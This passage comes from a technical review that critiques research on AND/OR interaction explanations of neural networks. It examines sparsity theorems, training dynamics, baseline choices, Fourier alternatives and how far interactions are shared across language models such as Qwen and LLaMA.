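$\kappa$ was usually low for the coloured pictures. Li and Zhang conclude that the networks had collapsed to a simple model with no interactions between image patches. But their formula only counts sets of three or more patches, so a low $\kappa$ doesn't rule out interactions between pairs.

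The networks in the paper's accuracy table scored 100% on the coloured pictures and 95.67% to 96.43% on the originals, yet they combined parts less with the coloured ones. So high accuracy isn't enough to make a network combine parts, and the task has to require it as well.

A network can therefore pass all four tests without combining any parts. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the bird score for each of eight visible blue parts and does nothing else. It has eight salient interactions out of 255 possible, or about 3%, which is sparser than the 4% to 16% that Li and Zhang found in ordinary networks. The same eight interactions recur on every bird, so a dictionary of eight entries covers them all. Another network that learned the same shortcut would have the same eight, and each of them always raises the score.

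Sparsity alone therefore can't show that a network has learned concepts in Li and Zhang's sense. Even the four tests together aren't enough without a further check, such as $\kappa$, that sets of several parts contribute a fair share of the strength.

A simple rule may not look sparse either. If a network's score jumps as soon as any blue part is visible and then stays at that level, the AND formula gives all 255 sets an effect of the same size, positive for odd-sized sets and negative for even-sized ones. The resulting $\kappa$ is 0.86, although a single OR interaction would describe the same network.

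The networks learned "blue", a human concept that is easy to name, but masking only shows that each region of the bird affects the output separately. To find out that the regions matter because of their colour, a researcher would have to change the colour or look inside the network.

### What an untrained network looks like

A network with random parameters is a natural control because it has learned nothing. In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the interaction strength in untrained networks lies in medium-sized sets, with little in very small or very large ones. The distribution of strength by order, or set size, is therefore spindle-shaped.

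They explain the spindle by assuming that every interaction effect in an untrained network is random noise with the same variance. The strength at each order is then proportional to the number of sets of that order, and medium-sized sets are the most numerous. The assumption is stronger than it needs to be. If the noise is instead in the network's scores, larger sets have larger effects, but the result is still a spindle. For an input with ten parts, the two assumptions give these shares of the total strength:

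| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Equal noise in every effect | 1% | 4% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Equal noise in every score | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 3% | 0.5% |

So we would expect roughly a spindle when there are no patterns to find. This makes the spindle a useful reference for trained networks, whose strength is distributed differently.

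The distribution by order doesn't show how untrained networks would do on the four tests. Researchers could give two untrained networks the same photographs and calculate the overlap of their salient interactions. Any overlap would come from the photographs, the masking and the network design, and researchers could subtract it from the overlap between trained networks.

### Two phases of training

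The same 2024 study then tracked the interactions during training. It covered image networks such as LeNet, AlexNet and VGG, two small versions of the language model BERT that judged the sentiment of film reviews, and a network for 3D objects. Each network trained for 512 epochs, or passes through the training data.

Zhang and colleagues describe two phases. In the first, medium- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones grow, until the network relies almost entirely on small sets. In the second, interactions of increasingly high order appear. During this second phase, the gap between the network's loss (average error) on training and test data widens, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

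In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the same sequence in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was in single image parts and pairs of parts.

In their 2026 work, Zhang and colleagues divide interaction strengths by the average strength at that point in training, because a network's scores grow enormously as it trains. A falling curve for medium-order interactions could therefore mean that they weakened, or that they stayed the same while low-order ones grew.

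The match with overfitting is also not fully independent, because in the 2024 study Zhang and colleagues set the boundary between the phases at the epoch where the loss gap began to grow. They found that most networks had only low-order interactions just before that epoch, which is informative, but a stricter test would locate the boundary from the interactions alone and then compare it with the loss. They also note that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, so the network is still learning useful interactions alongside the overfitted ones.

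### Why simple interactions come first

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat the interactions of the fully trained network as a target and ask which effects $w_T$ would fit that target best at an earlier stage, when the network's parameters are still noisy. The noise affects large sets more than small ones, with a variance that doubles for each additional part. Averaging over the noise turns the problem into minimising

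$$\text{average over } S \text{ of } \Big(y_S - \sum_{T \subseteq S} w_T\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{T} 2^{|T|}\, w_T^2$$

Here $y_S$ is the trained network's score when only the parts in $S$ are visible, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. The first term rewards matching the scores. The second penalises large effects, 32 times as heavily for a set of six parts as for a single part.

The simplest case has only one interaction, with $k$ parts and a final effect of $w^*$. The best fit is then

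$$w = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k \sigma^2}$$

At a noise level of $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a single part has 96% of its final effect, while a set of six parts has about 2%. The set of six reaches 71% when $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0001. If training gradually reduces the noise, simple interactions appear before complex ones, as in the second phase. According to Ren and colleagues, during the first phase the network discards its random initial interactions and moves towards the best fit for a high noise level.

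They call this a proof of the two-phase dynamics, but it depends on the assumption that training acts like a steady reduction of noise. The predicted distributions matched those of real networks well. However, they took the target interactions from the trained network itself and chose the $\sigma^2$ that fitted best at each epoch. The comparison therefore tests whether adjusting one number per epoch can reproduce the whole distribution of interactions across orders, not whether the noise in a real network falls as the theory requires.

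### Which interactions carry over to new data

Even if a network learns simple interactions first, those interactions could fail to be useful beyond the training data. To test this, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose training a second network, the baseline network, on the test data. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the baseline network and has the same sign there. Searching for each interaction across many test inputs instead takes a lot of work, especially for text, where few sentences contain the same words.

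The Tiny-ImageNet split described earlier is a test of this kind, with the second VGG-16 as the baseline network. The shared effect drops from over 70% for single parts to 32.75% for sets of six, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that low-order interactions generalise better than high-order ones. They also conclude that positive interactions generalise better than negative ones.

The 70% should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, though. Ten parts give only ten sets of order one. If all ten were salient in both networks and the signs were random, about half of the effect would count as shared. Ten parts give 210 sets of order six, and if 20 of them were salient in each network, only about 5% of the effect would be shared by chance. The 32.75% may therefore be further above chance than the 70%.

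High-order effects are also harder to measure. The effect of a single part is the difference between two scores, while the effect of a set of six parts combines 64 scores. If two networks' scores differ by small independent amounts, their six-part effects will typically differ by 5.7 times as much as their single-part effects. Two networks with nearly the same scores could therefore disagree about many large sets. The same problem affects the 2024 study's evidence that the similarity between training and test images declines with order.

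Chance could also explain part of the gap between positive and negative effects. If both networks have more positive interactions than negative ones, a positive interaction in one network is more likely to match one in the other by chance.

The split also doesn't show that the data caused the mismatch. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting values differ too, as Li and Zhang's pairs did. Training two networks on the same half and measuring their overlap would show how much of the mismatch comes from the starting values. Without that comparison, the results measure how much two networks share when they have seen different images of the same 200 categories, which is still a good test of transfer across models.

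He and colleagues use their measure to describe three phases of training instead of two, splitting the old second phase at the point where further complexity stops being useful. In the first phase, the network loses many interactions that don't generalise and gains a few simple ones that do. In the second, it learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, and the test loss keeps falling but starts to level off. In the third, almost nothing new that it learns generalises, the loss gap continues to widen and the test loss may rise.

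They also write that learning non-generalisable interactions is the direct cause of the loss gap. Their evidence is that the gap changes during training together with the number of interactions and how well those interactions generalise on average. To show causation, one would have to prevent a network from learning the non-generalisable interactions, or remove them afterwards, and see whether the gap closed.

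Cheng, Zhang and colleagues come closer to an intervention in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025). They argue that generalisable interactions are strongest at low order and weaken as order rises, while non-generalisable ones form a spindle, peaking at middle orders. To test this, they injected non-generalisable features into trained networks and found that the new interactions formed a spindle. They justify this method by saying that overfitted interactions act like random noise on most inputs. But if the injected features act like noise, simple counting predicts a spindle. The experiment shows what noise does to a trained network, but it's less clear that overfitting in ordinary training works the same way.

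Their other evidence comes from networks trained past the point where the loss gap opens. They subtracted the earlier distribution of strength from the later one and again found a spindle. But they used the absolute size of the difference, so the result doesn't show whether strength rose or fell at each order.

### Patterns with a known answer

All of these experiments change how much there is to learn. Another way to check the method is to start from a known rule and test whether the method finds it. It is certain to find one type of rule. If a score equals $c$ when every part in a set $T$ is visible and 0 otherwise, the formula gives $T$ an effect of $c$ and every other set an effect of zero. Li and Zhang list this among the formula's axioms.

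The AND formula recovers a rule exactly only when the rule is itself an AND. Suppose a score is 1 when at least two of three parts are visible and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives +1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. These effects add up to the correct score, but the strongest "concept" is a negative effect for having all three parts, which nobody would recognise as the rule.

The result also depends on the baseline values. Take a score that multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, masking any input makes the score 0, and the formula assigns an effect only to the triple. With a baseline of 0.5, it assigns the same effect, 0.125, to the triple, every pair and every single input, so one three-way pattern looks like seven equal interactions. Ren and colleagues (2021) adjust the baseline values to make the list as short as possible, but they start from the average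 over the data and allow only small changes. If the average were 0.5, the search might never get close to 0.

These examples concern handwritten formulas, whereas a trained network only approximates its task. Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case in Li and Zhang's study where the correct rule is known in advance. X wins by filling one of eight lines. On a board where X has filled only the middle row, a network that followed this rule exactly would have one salient interaction, among the three squares of that row, apart from the constant score of the fully masked board.

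Li and Zhang show interaction effects for boards with a completed middle row and for those with a completed right-hand column. The same interaction usually had a similar effect on different boards. These results are encouraging, but to calculate a recovery rate we would still need to know, for each of the eight winning lines, how often that line was the strongest interaction and how many other interactions appeared beside it.

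If the tic-tac-toe networks had 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, the usual range for Li and Zhang, then they had dozens that the rule doesn't need, even though they classified every test board correctly. Some of these could reflect something the network really computes, such as how many squares X holds. Others could come from the masking, which replaces a square with an average value that no real board contains. The network never had to learn how to handle such a value, and its 100% accuracy on finished games doesn't show how it responds to one.

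## What has been proved about sparsity

Trained networks usually have few salient interactions on any one input. The Shanghai group has tried to prove that this sparsity is expected, given how a network's score responds to masking. Ren, Gao and colleagues published a first theorem in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues proposed a second, with simpler conditions, in August 2026.

Both theorems work with average scores. Suppose exactly $m$ of an input's $n$ parts are visible. How far the score rises above that of the fully masked input depends on which $m$ parts they are, and averaging over every possible choice gives

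$$\bar u^{(m)} = \text{average over all } S \text{ with } |S| = m \text{ of } \big(v(x_S) - v(x_\emptyset)\big)$$

In the made-up face classifier, this average is 0.28 with one visible part, 0.57 with two and 2.85 with all three.

### The conditions of the 2024 theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues assume the following about a network and an input:

1. *Order limit.* Sets of more than $M$ parts have no interaction effect, for some $M$ smaller than $n$.
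2. *Monotonicity.* The average $\bar u^{(m)}$ never falls as $m$ increases.
3. *Slow decline.* Masking doesn't reduce the average too quickly. For some positive constant $p$ and any $m' \leq m$, $\bar u^{(m')} \geq (m'/m)^p\, \bar u^{(m)}$.

With $p = 1$, a network given half of the parts keeps at least half of its score on average. With $p = 1.5$, the guaranteed share is 35%, and with $p = 10$, it is 0.1%.

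The argument for monotonicity and slow decline is that photographs often show partly hidden objects. A well-trained network should therefore be more confident when it sees more of an object, and it shouldn't lose nearly all its confidence when it sees less.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also give a stronger version of the order limit, in which all the score's derivatives above order $M$ are zero. This implies the plain version because the effect of a set is the sum of the terms in the score's Taylor expansion around the baseline values that involve every part in the set and no other parts. An interaction among five parts therefore requires a non-zero derivative of at least fifth order. The plain version is enough for the proof, and it applies more widely because many networks are piecewise linear and have no high-order derivatives in the strict sense.

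### From averages to a count

The proof starts by adding up the effects of each order. Let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of the effects of all sets with $k$ parts. If we reveal $m$ parts at random, a given set of $k$ parts is fully visible with probability $q_{m,k} = \binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The average score is therefore a weighted sum of the totals:

$$\bar u^{(m)} = q_{m,1}\,A^{(1)} + q_{m,2}\,A^{(2)} + \dots + q_{m,M}\,A^{(M)}$$

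In the face example, the totals are 0.85 for single parts, 0 for pairs and 2.0 for the triple. When two of the three parts are visible, each part is visible two-thirds of the time, so the average is 0.85 × 2/3 ≈ 0.57.

There is one such equation for every $m$, and Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that together they have only one solution for the totals. The averages therefore determine the totals, so any limit on the averages also limits the totals. Monotonicity implies that the averages are at least zero, and slow decline implies that $\bar u^{(m)}$ is at most $m^p\, \bar u^{(1)}$. The proof then writes each total in powers of $n$, with a leading term of $\lambda^{(k)} n^{p+\delta}$, where $\lambda^{(k)}$ lies between −1 and 1. The limits on the averages give an upper bound on $\delta$.

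A total can be small even when the individual effects are large, because positive and negative effects cancel. To get from totals to a count, Ren, Gao and colleagues therefore introduce a cancellation coefficient:

$$\eta^{(k)} = \frac{\sum_{|S|=k} I(S)}{\sum_{|S|=k} |I(S)|}$$

If six pairs have an effect of +1 and four have an effect of −1, the total is 2, the combined size is 10 and $\eta^{(2)}$ is 0.2. Dividing the total by $\eta^{(k)}$ recovers the combined size. Each salient interaction adds at least the threshold $\tau$ to that size, so the number of salient interactions of order $k$ satisfies

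$$R^{(k)} \leq \frac{\bar u^{(1)}}{\tau\, |\eta^{(k)}|}\, \Big|\lambda^{(k)} n^{p+\delta} + \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor p \rfloor - 1} a_i^{(k)}\, n^i\Big|$$

where the $a$ terms are the remaining digits. If $\delta$ is small and $\eta^{(k)}$ isn't, the count grows roughly as $n^p$. For 20 parts and $p = 1.5$, $n^p$ is about 89, while the number of possible sets is over a million.

### What the bound leaves open

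The conditions don't force $\delta$ to be small, though. For example, a network could score a ten-part input 1 if at least one of nine particular parts is visible, and 0 otherwise. This network meets the order limit with $M = 9$, the value that Ren, Gao and colleagues use in their calculations for ten-part inputs. Its average score is 0.9 with one part visible and 1 with more, so it meets monotonicity, and it meets slow decline with a $p$ of only 0.16. Yet $\delta$ is about 2, and 511 of the network's 1,023 AND effects are +1 or −1. The nonzero effects within each order all have the same sign, so cancellation doesn't explain this.

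Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss patterns of this kind, such as a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. They treat these patterns as exceptions that break the order limit and suggest first removing each one as a single concept. But an OR pattern breaks the limit only if it involves more than $M$ parts. A small $M$ would rule out the example, but then the order limit alone would account for most of the sparsity. With $M = 3$, at most 175 of the 1,023 sets can have any effect.

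The right-hand side of the bound also simplifies to the combined size of the effects of order $k$, divided by the threshold. This is because the expression between the bars, times $\bar u^{(1)}$, is the size of the total $A^{(k)}$, and dividing that by $|\eta^{(k)}|$ gives the combined size of the effects. The same limit on the number of large entries holds for any list of numbers. In the face example, the combined size of all the effects is 2.85 and the threshold is 0.1, so the bound allows up to 28 salient interactions, although only seven interactions are possible.

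Ren, Gao and colleagues compared the bound with the real counts for three language models and one small network. The bound averaged between 184 and 293, four to seven times the real count. This shows how loose the bound is, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the real count can't exceed the bound for any network.

### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues drop the order limit and allow OR interactions, so the blue sky now takes one interaction instead of hundreds. They rescale the score so that it is 0 for the fully masked input and no more than 1 for the full one. Then they set two criteria for the average score $\bar v^{(k)}$ with $k$ parts visible. Monotonicity is now strict, so each additional part must raise the average. Smoothness limits how much the gain from one more part can differ from the gain from the part before:

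$$\Big|\bar v^{(i+2)} - 2\bar v^{(i+1)} + \bar v^{(i)}\Big| \leq \frac{C}{n}$$

If the average for a ten-part input rises linearly to 1, each part adds 0.1. With $C = 1$, that gain can change by up to 0.1 from one part to the next, so it could double or drop to zero in one step.

The upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

$M$, which earlier meant the highest order, is now the smallest value of a sum, taken over all lists of AND and OR interactions that reproduce the network's averages to within $\epsilon$. To compute the sum for a list, one adds up the effects of each order and type, then adds the absolute values of these totals. $\epsilon$ is also the threshold for salience. The coefficient $\eta$ still compares the totals with the combined size of the effects, but now over all orders at once.

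Computing $M$ requires only the $n+1$ averages. For each setting of $n$, $C$ and $\epsilon$, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet both criteria and reported the 95th percentile of $M$. This simulation shows what is typical of randomly drawn sequences, but it doesn't give a limit on $M$ that holds for every network meeting the criteria.

In the simplest case, the average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and setting $\epsilon$ to 0.02 gives an $M$ of 0.98. With the mean values of $\eta$ that Zhang and colleagues measured, $U$ is then about 130 for language models and 200 for image networks, out of 2,048 candidates. The average counts in real models, 10.2 to 79.1, are well below both bounds.

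A network can be sparse without meeting the criteria. For example, a network that scores 1 when all ten parts are visible and 0 otherwise has a single AND interaction. Its average score stays at 0 until the last part appears, which violates strict monotonicity. The average then jumps to 1, which violates smoothness unless $C$ is at least 10.

### How much rests on cancellation

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured $\eta$ and didn't derive it. Its mean was 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks. At 0.376, the stronger sign accounts for about 69% of the combined size within orders, and the weaker sign for the rest. At 0.247, the stronger sign's share is about 62%. $\eta$ was above 0.1 on more than 96.6% of samples for language models and 86.9% for image networks.

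Without this measurement, the criteria would allow networks that are far from sparse. Suppose each visible part of a ten-part input adds 0.1 to the score. Now suppose that, for each number of visible parts from one to nine, a random half of the scores rise by 0.05 and the other half fall by 0.05. (For two and for eight visible parts the number of scores is odd, so one stays unchanged.) The average score still rises linearly with the number of visible parts, so both criteria hold and $M$ is still 0.98. But almost all of the 1,023 AND effects are now larger than 0.02. Allowing OR interactions wouldn't shorten the list much, because the pattern of changes is arbitrary.

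The bound stays valid in this example because $\eta$ falls sharply. Above order 1, the positive and negative effects cancel completely, $\eta$ for the AND effects drops to about 0.004, and $U$ rises above 10,000. The averages alone can't distinguish this network from a sparse one.

But computing $\eta$ requires every interaction effect, and anyone who has those can count the salient ones directly. Ren, Gao and colleagues write that their theory guarantees sparsity without the need to compute the interactions. They offer a way to check monotonicity and estimate $p$ with fewer runs of the network, but no similar method for $\eta$. Their method samples some masked inputs for each number of visible parts. With 100 samples per number, a 20-part input would take about 2,000 runs instead of a million.

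A high $\eta$ is also partly a result of sparsity. A network with only one interaction of each order has an $\eta$ of 1, since no two interactions of the same order can cancel. For $U$ to be an upper bound, $\eta$ has to come from a list of interactions whose totals reach the minimum $M$. If the totals are larger, the real count can exceed $M/(\eta\epsilon)$.

### How often the conditions hold

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested monotonicity on sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The models predicted the next word, and the input parts were ten meaningful words from each sentence.

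| Model | Sentences that met monotonicity | Salient interactions when met | Salient interactions when not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 29.06 | 42.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.71 | 79.71 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.16 | 65.94 |

Sentences that broke monotonicity had 1.5 to 2.2 times as many salient interactions as the others, so the condition is associated with greater sparsity. But even the highest average was only about 8% of the 1,024 possible interactions. Something other than the theorem must explain why the sentences that broke monotonicity were sparse too.

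The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Ren, Gao and colleagues discarded sentences where revealing all ten words raised the log-odds of the predicted word by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the ten words together barely raise the score, the average is more likely to fall at some point as more words are revealed.

They attribute the exceptions to insufficient training, given how varied sentences are, but better training wouldn't remove all such exceptions. Suppose a network scores how positive a review is, and its input is "not boring". Sensible scores might be −0.2 for "not" alone, −2 for "boring" alone and +1 for both. The average score is then 0 with no words, −1.1 with one word and +1 with both, which breaks monotonicity even though the individual scores are sensible.

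For slow decline, Ren, Gao and colleagues found that $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5 in the three language models. They also trained a small network to judge whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones, a task where every part matters. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and its $p$ was between 9.9 and 19.7. With ten parts and a $p$ of 9.9, $n^p$ is about eight billion, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

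Zhang and colleagues report that their two criteria hold for most samples. For images, they checked the criteria on one division of the picture and did their counting on another. For the check, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 parts that covered the whole picture, but for the counts they used only the ten most active blocks. The criteria could hold for one division and fail for the other.

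### Sparse scores outside neural networks

Neither theorem involves layers, parameters or training, so both can apply to something other than a neural network, such as an exam with ten questions whose mark is the sum of the points. If each answer is a part and a blank is its masked version, the exam has ten interactions, all of order 1. It meets every condition of both theorems, with $p = 1$ and perfectly smooth averages.

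The Shanghai group accepts this and regards it as a strength. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that other black-box systems may show it too. But the theorems also apply to an exam mark, so at most they show that a short list is unsurprising for a score that rises steadily as more parts appear.

The theorems also apply to one input at a time, so they can't establish transfer across inputs. A network could rely on the eyes and nose in one photograph and on the mouth and hair in the next, with two interactions each time, and meet the conditions on both. The theorems don't establish discrimination power either, because the pair of cheeks could raise the score on one face and lower it on another, provided that other parts keep the averages rising. They treat the parts as interchangeable labels, so they don't show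 whether an interaction means anything to a person.

### Sparse in which building blocks?

Ren and colleagues proved in 2021 that no other formula recovers every score, but their proof assumes that each effect enters the sum only when all its parts are visible. Other building blocks also reproduce the score on every masked input, and the list of effects can be short with one set of building blocks and long with another.

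The Fourier transform is one alternative. It builds the score from parity functions. The parity function of a set is +1 when an even number of its parts are visible and −1 when the number is odd. The score is then a weighted sum:

$$v(x_S) = \sum_{K \subseteq N} (-1)^{|K \cap S|}\, F(K)$$

where $F(K)$ is the weight of the parity function for the set $K$. If a network's score is itself the parity function of three parts, it has one Fourier term. In AND terms, it has eight non-zero effects, which are +1 for the empty set, −2 for each single part, +4 for each pair and −8 for the triple. An AND among three parts is the reverse case, with one AND effect but eight Fourier terms of size 1/8.

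| Score on three parts | AND effects | OR effects | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all are visible, otherwise 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 if any is visible, otherwise 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Parity | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Each visible part adds 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

(The counts include a constant term where the score needs one.)

Parity also breaks monotonicity, since its average alternates between +1 and −1. So the theorems exclude the kind of function for which AND interactions work worst. Ren, Gao and colleagues say that parity isn't typical of classification because it contains no patterns to infer from. That claim about tasks is reasonable for photographs, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

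The choice of building blocks matters most for large sets. If a score involves only sets of up to three parts out of ten, it needs at most 176 terms in any of these systems. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX*, a Fourier-based explanation method, that network scores tend to be sparse in Fourier terms too, with the large terms involving few parts. A short list of AND interactions could therefore mean only that few parts combine at a time, so it is not evidence that the network computes with ANDs.

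Kang and colleagues also criticise AND effects on practical grounds. They write that an earlier algorithm that searched for a sparse list of these effects failed in practice because ANDs overlap and amplify noise. Suppose a ten-part input contains one six-part AND of size $c$, and every score has a random error of typical size $\sigma$. The measured AND effect combines 64 scores, so its error is about $8\sigma$, or $8\sigma/c$ relative to its size. In Fourier terms, the same pattern appears as 64 terms of size $c/64$, each with an error of about $\sigma/32$. The relative error of each term is therefore about $2\sigma/c$, four times smaller than that of the AND effect.

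### A search that favours short lists

The search for the best split between AND and OR interactions favours short lists by design. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but say it is still an open question whether the resulting lists are sparse, and report that the lists were sparse in their experiments.

That answer would be stronger with a control, but we can calculate part of one. With ten parts, the search sets 2,048 effects to match 1,024 scores. By a standard result in linear programming, at least one best exact solution has at most 1,024 non-zero effects, whatever the scores. The search can therefore set half of the effects to zero even for random scores. It can't reduce the list to the observed average of 10.2 to 79.1 effects unless the scores have some structure.

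The method also allows small errors, which shortens the lists further. Researchers could measure the combined effect by shuffling a network's 1,024 scores among the masked inputs and repeating the search. The difference between the two lists would show how much of the sparsity comes from the network.

The tolerance matters especially for the order limit. Ren, Gao and colleagues let the search correct each score by up to 4% of the difference in score between the full and the fully masked input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies how further training on example answers changes language models, allows only 1%. A six-part effect is calculated from 64 scores, so correcting each by 4% could shift the effect by up to 2.56 times the difference between the full and the fully masked input. The search would rarely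 go that far, because shifting one effect disturbs others. Still, the evidence that large sets have almost no effect in language models comes from lists that had already been corrected this way. Plots with and without the correction would show whether the order limit holds in the raw scores.

### What takes the place of a masked part

The baseline value affects the conditions as well as the counts. In the Taylor expansion behind the order limit, every term in a set's effect has as a factor the difference between each part's real value and its baseline value. A part that already equals its baseline therefore has no effect and can't belong to any interaction. For example, if the baseline for handwritten digits is zero and blank paper is also zero, masking a blank area changes nothing. But the gaps on the left distinguish a 3 from an 8, so a network could depend on them heavily and the method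 would miss it.

Masking can also create inputs unlike any in the network's training data. The argument for monotonicity is based on partly hidden objects, but in real photographs objects are hidden by things like hands or trees, while masking covers them with patches of average colour. A network can handle trees well and still respond erratically to these patches. Its interactions would then partly describe how it responds to the patches.

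The group has several ways of limiting the problem. In their experiments with language models, Ren, Gao and colleagues mask only ten words of a passage that is at least 30 words long, so even the "fully masked" input remains mostly readable. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use a vector meant to carry no information. One could test whether the network treats it that way by comparing the scores with those for many random replacement words.

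*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), as Ren, Gao and colleagues describe it, uses the sparsity of interactions to define the best baseline value. This is a sensible way to choose a baseline if one already believes that networks use few interactions. But a short list of interactions found this way isn't evidence for that belief, since another baseline might have given a longer list for the same network.

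## Interactions in language models

Few sentences contain the same words, so studies of interactions in language models have mostly compared different models on the same prompt. Most of this work comes from the Shanghai group. A group at Berkeley has instead studied how to find interactions in texts with hundreds of words, and its results are a partly independent check on sparsity.

### Two models, one prompt

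In June 2026, Lou and colleagues compared 16 language models with publicly available parameters. The models included six versions of Qwen, three of LLaMA and older models such as BERT-large. The largest had 14 billion parameters. The prompts were the openings of 20 sentences from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each prompt, the researchers randomly chose ten meaningful words as the input parts and left the other words visible.

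Two models can be compared only if both are scored on the same next word, so Lou and colleagues ranked all possible next words by each model's score, added the two ranks and took the word with the lowest total. As in the Tiny-ImageNet comparison, an interaction counted as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. In one example, the words "strong" and "spatial" form an AND interaction that adds 0.87 to the score for "variation". A second model shares this interaction only if the same two words form a salient AND interaction there that also raises the score.

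Few interactions met this standard. Each prediction had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. Since 2 + 78 and 22 + 58 both equal 80, Lou and colleagues probably kept about 80 interactions for each model and prompt. If so, between 2.5% and 27.5% of the interactions they kept for a model were shared.

Some of this overlap would happen by chance. Ten words can form 2,046 AND and OR interactions. Two random lists of 80 would share about three, and one or two of those would have the same sign if signs were random. If both models used only sets of one to three words, there would be 350 possible interactions, and about nine would match in both set and sign. The top of the reported range is well above both chance figures, but the bottom is not clearly above either.

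### A ratio that depends on cancellation

Lou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the more advanced models rely mainly on shared interactions. They base this on a ratio that compares two sums:

$$\kappa = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{unshared}}|}$$

Here $v_{\text{shared}}$ is the sum of the shared effects, with their signs, and $v_{\text{unshared}}$ is the same sum for the unshared effects. The ratio for each pair of models is the average of the ratios calculated from each side. On the financial texts, it was between 61% and 77% for pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. A caption gives this as "more than 2/3", but the low end of the range is below that. Pairs that included BERT-large, RoBERTa-large or Falcon-7B had lower ratios, and the pattern on WikiText was similar.

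The ratio can be high even when most of the total effect size comes from unshared interactions, because positive and negative effects cancel before the comparison. Suppose a model has 10 shared interactions, each with an effect of +0.5, and 60 unshared ones of size 0.2, of which 32 are positive and 28 are negative. The shared effects add up to 5 and the unshared ones to only 0.8, so the ratio is 5 / 5.8, or 86%. But if signs are ignored, the unshared effects add up to 12, and the shared interactions make up only 5 / 17, or 29%, of the total effect size.

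| Signs of the 60 unshared effects | Their sum | Ratio $\kappa$ | Shared part of total effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 positive, 30 negative | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| 32 positive, 28 negative | 0.8 | 86% | 29% |
| 45 positive, 15 negative | 6 | 45% | 29% |
| 60 positive | 12 | 29% | 29% |

Lou and colleagues interpret unshared interactions as noise specific to one model, because they found that these interactions cancel much more than shared ones, involve more words and have weaker effects on average. This may be right, but effects that cancel on the full prompt don't necessarily cancel on an edited one. If "bank" and "rate" together add 0.2 to the score while "bank" and "river" together subtract 0.2, the two effects cancel when all three words are visible, but masking "river" raises the score by 0.2. Unshared interactions of this kind would make two models agree on the original prompt and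 disagree after an edit.

The ratio is also well above zero when nothing meaningful is shared. If we take 80 effects of equal size with random signs and label any five "shared", the ratio averages a little over a quarter, though those five make up only 6% of the total effect size. The reported 61% to 77% is far above this average, but an order-matched baseline would make the comparison fairer.

Another limitation is that the ratio leaves out the score that remains when all ten words are masked. The rest of the prompt is still visible then and may already make the next word likely. If the log-odds are 4 with the ten words masked and 6 with them visible, the ratio describes only the increase of 2. The figures of 61% to 77% therefore don't measure how much of the whole prediction shared interactions explain.

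### Why stronger models might look alike

The higher ratios among newer models are the most interesting result in the study, and Lou and colleagues suggest that training pushes advanced models towards a common set of interactions. But the higher ratios may simply reflect how the next word was chosen. Two strong models often agree on the most likely word, so the word with the lowest total rank is one that both predict confidently. A strong and a weak model agree less, so the word chosen for them may be a compromise that neither considers very likely, and their interactions would then explain a less important score. Comparing the ratio only on prompts where both models have the same first choice would remove this difference.

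BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have a further disadvantage because they learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, but the study uses them to continue a text. This can't explain the low ratios of Falcon-7B, or of Qwen2.5-1.5B on WikiText, because both models learned to predict the next word.

Some of the models are also related. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B by training a LLaMA model further on text from its own larger model, so similarity between it and LLaMA3-8B is little evidence that independently trained models are alike. Lou and colleagues point out that ratios were high across model families too, but the training data of different families will also have overlapped, particularly for WikiText, since Wikipedia is a standard source of training text.

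Zhang and colleagues reported two more comparisons in August 2026, each between models from different families. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They used a next word that had the highest probability in both models, which avoids the problem of compromise words. In both comparisons, the models shared a large part of the interaction effect, most of all for single words and pairs of words. The researchers drew no strong conclusion about sets of eight to ten words, because few of those were salient.

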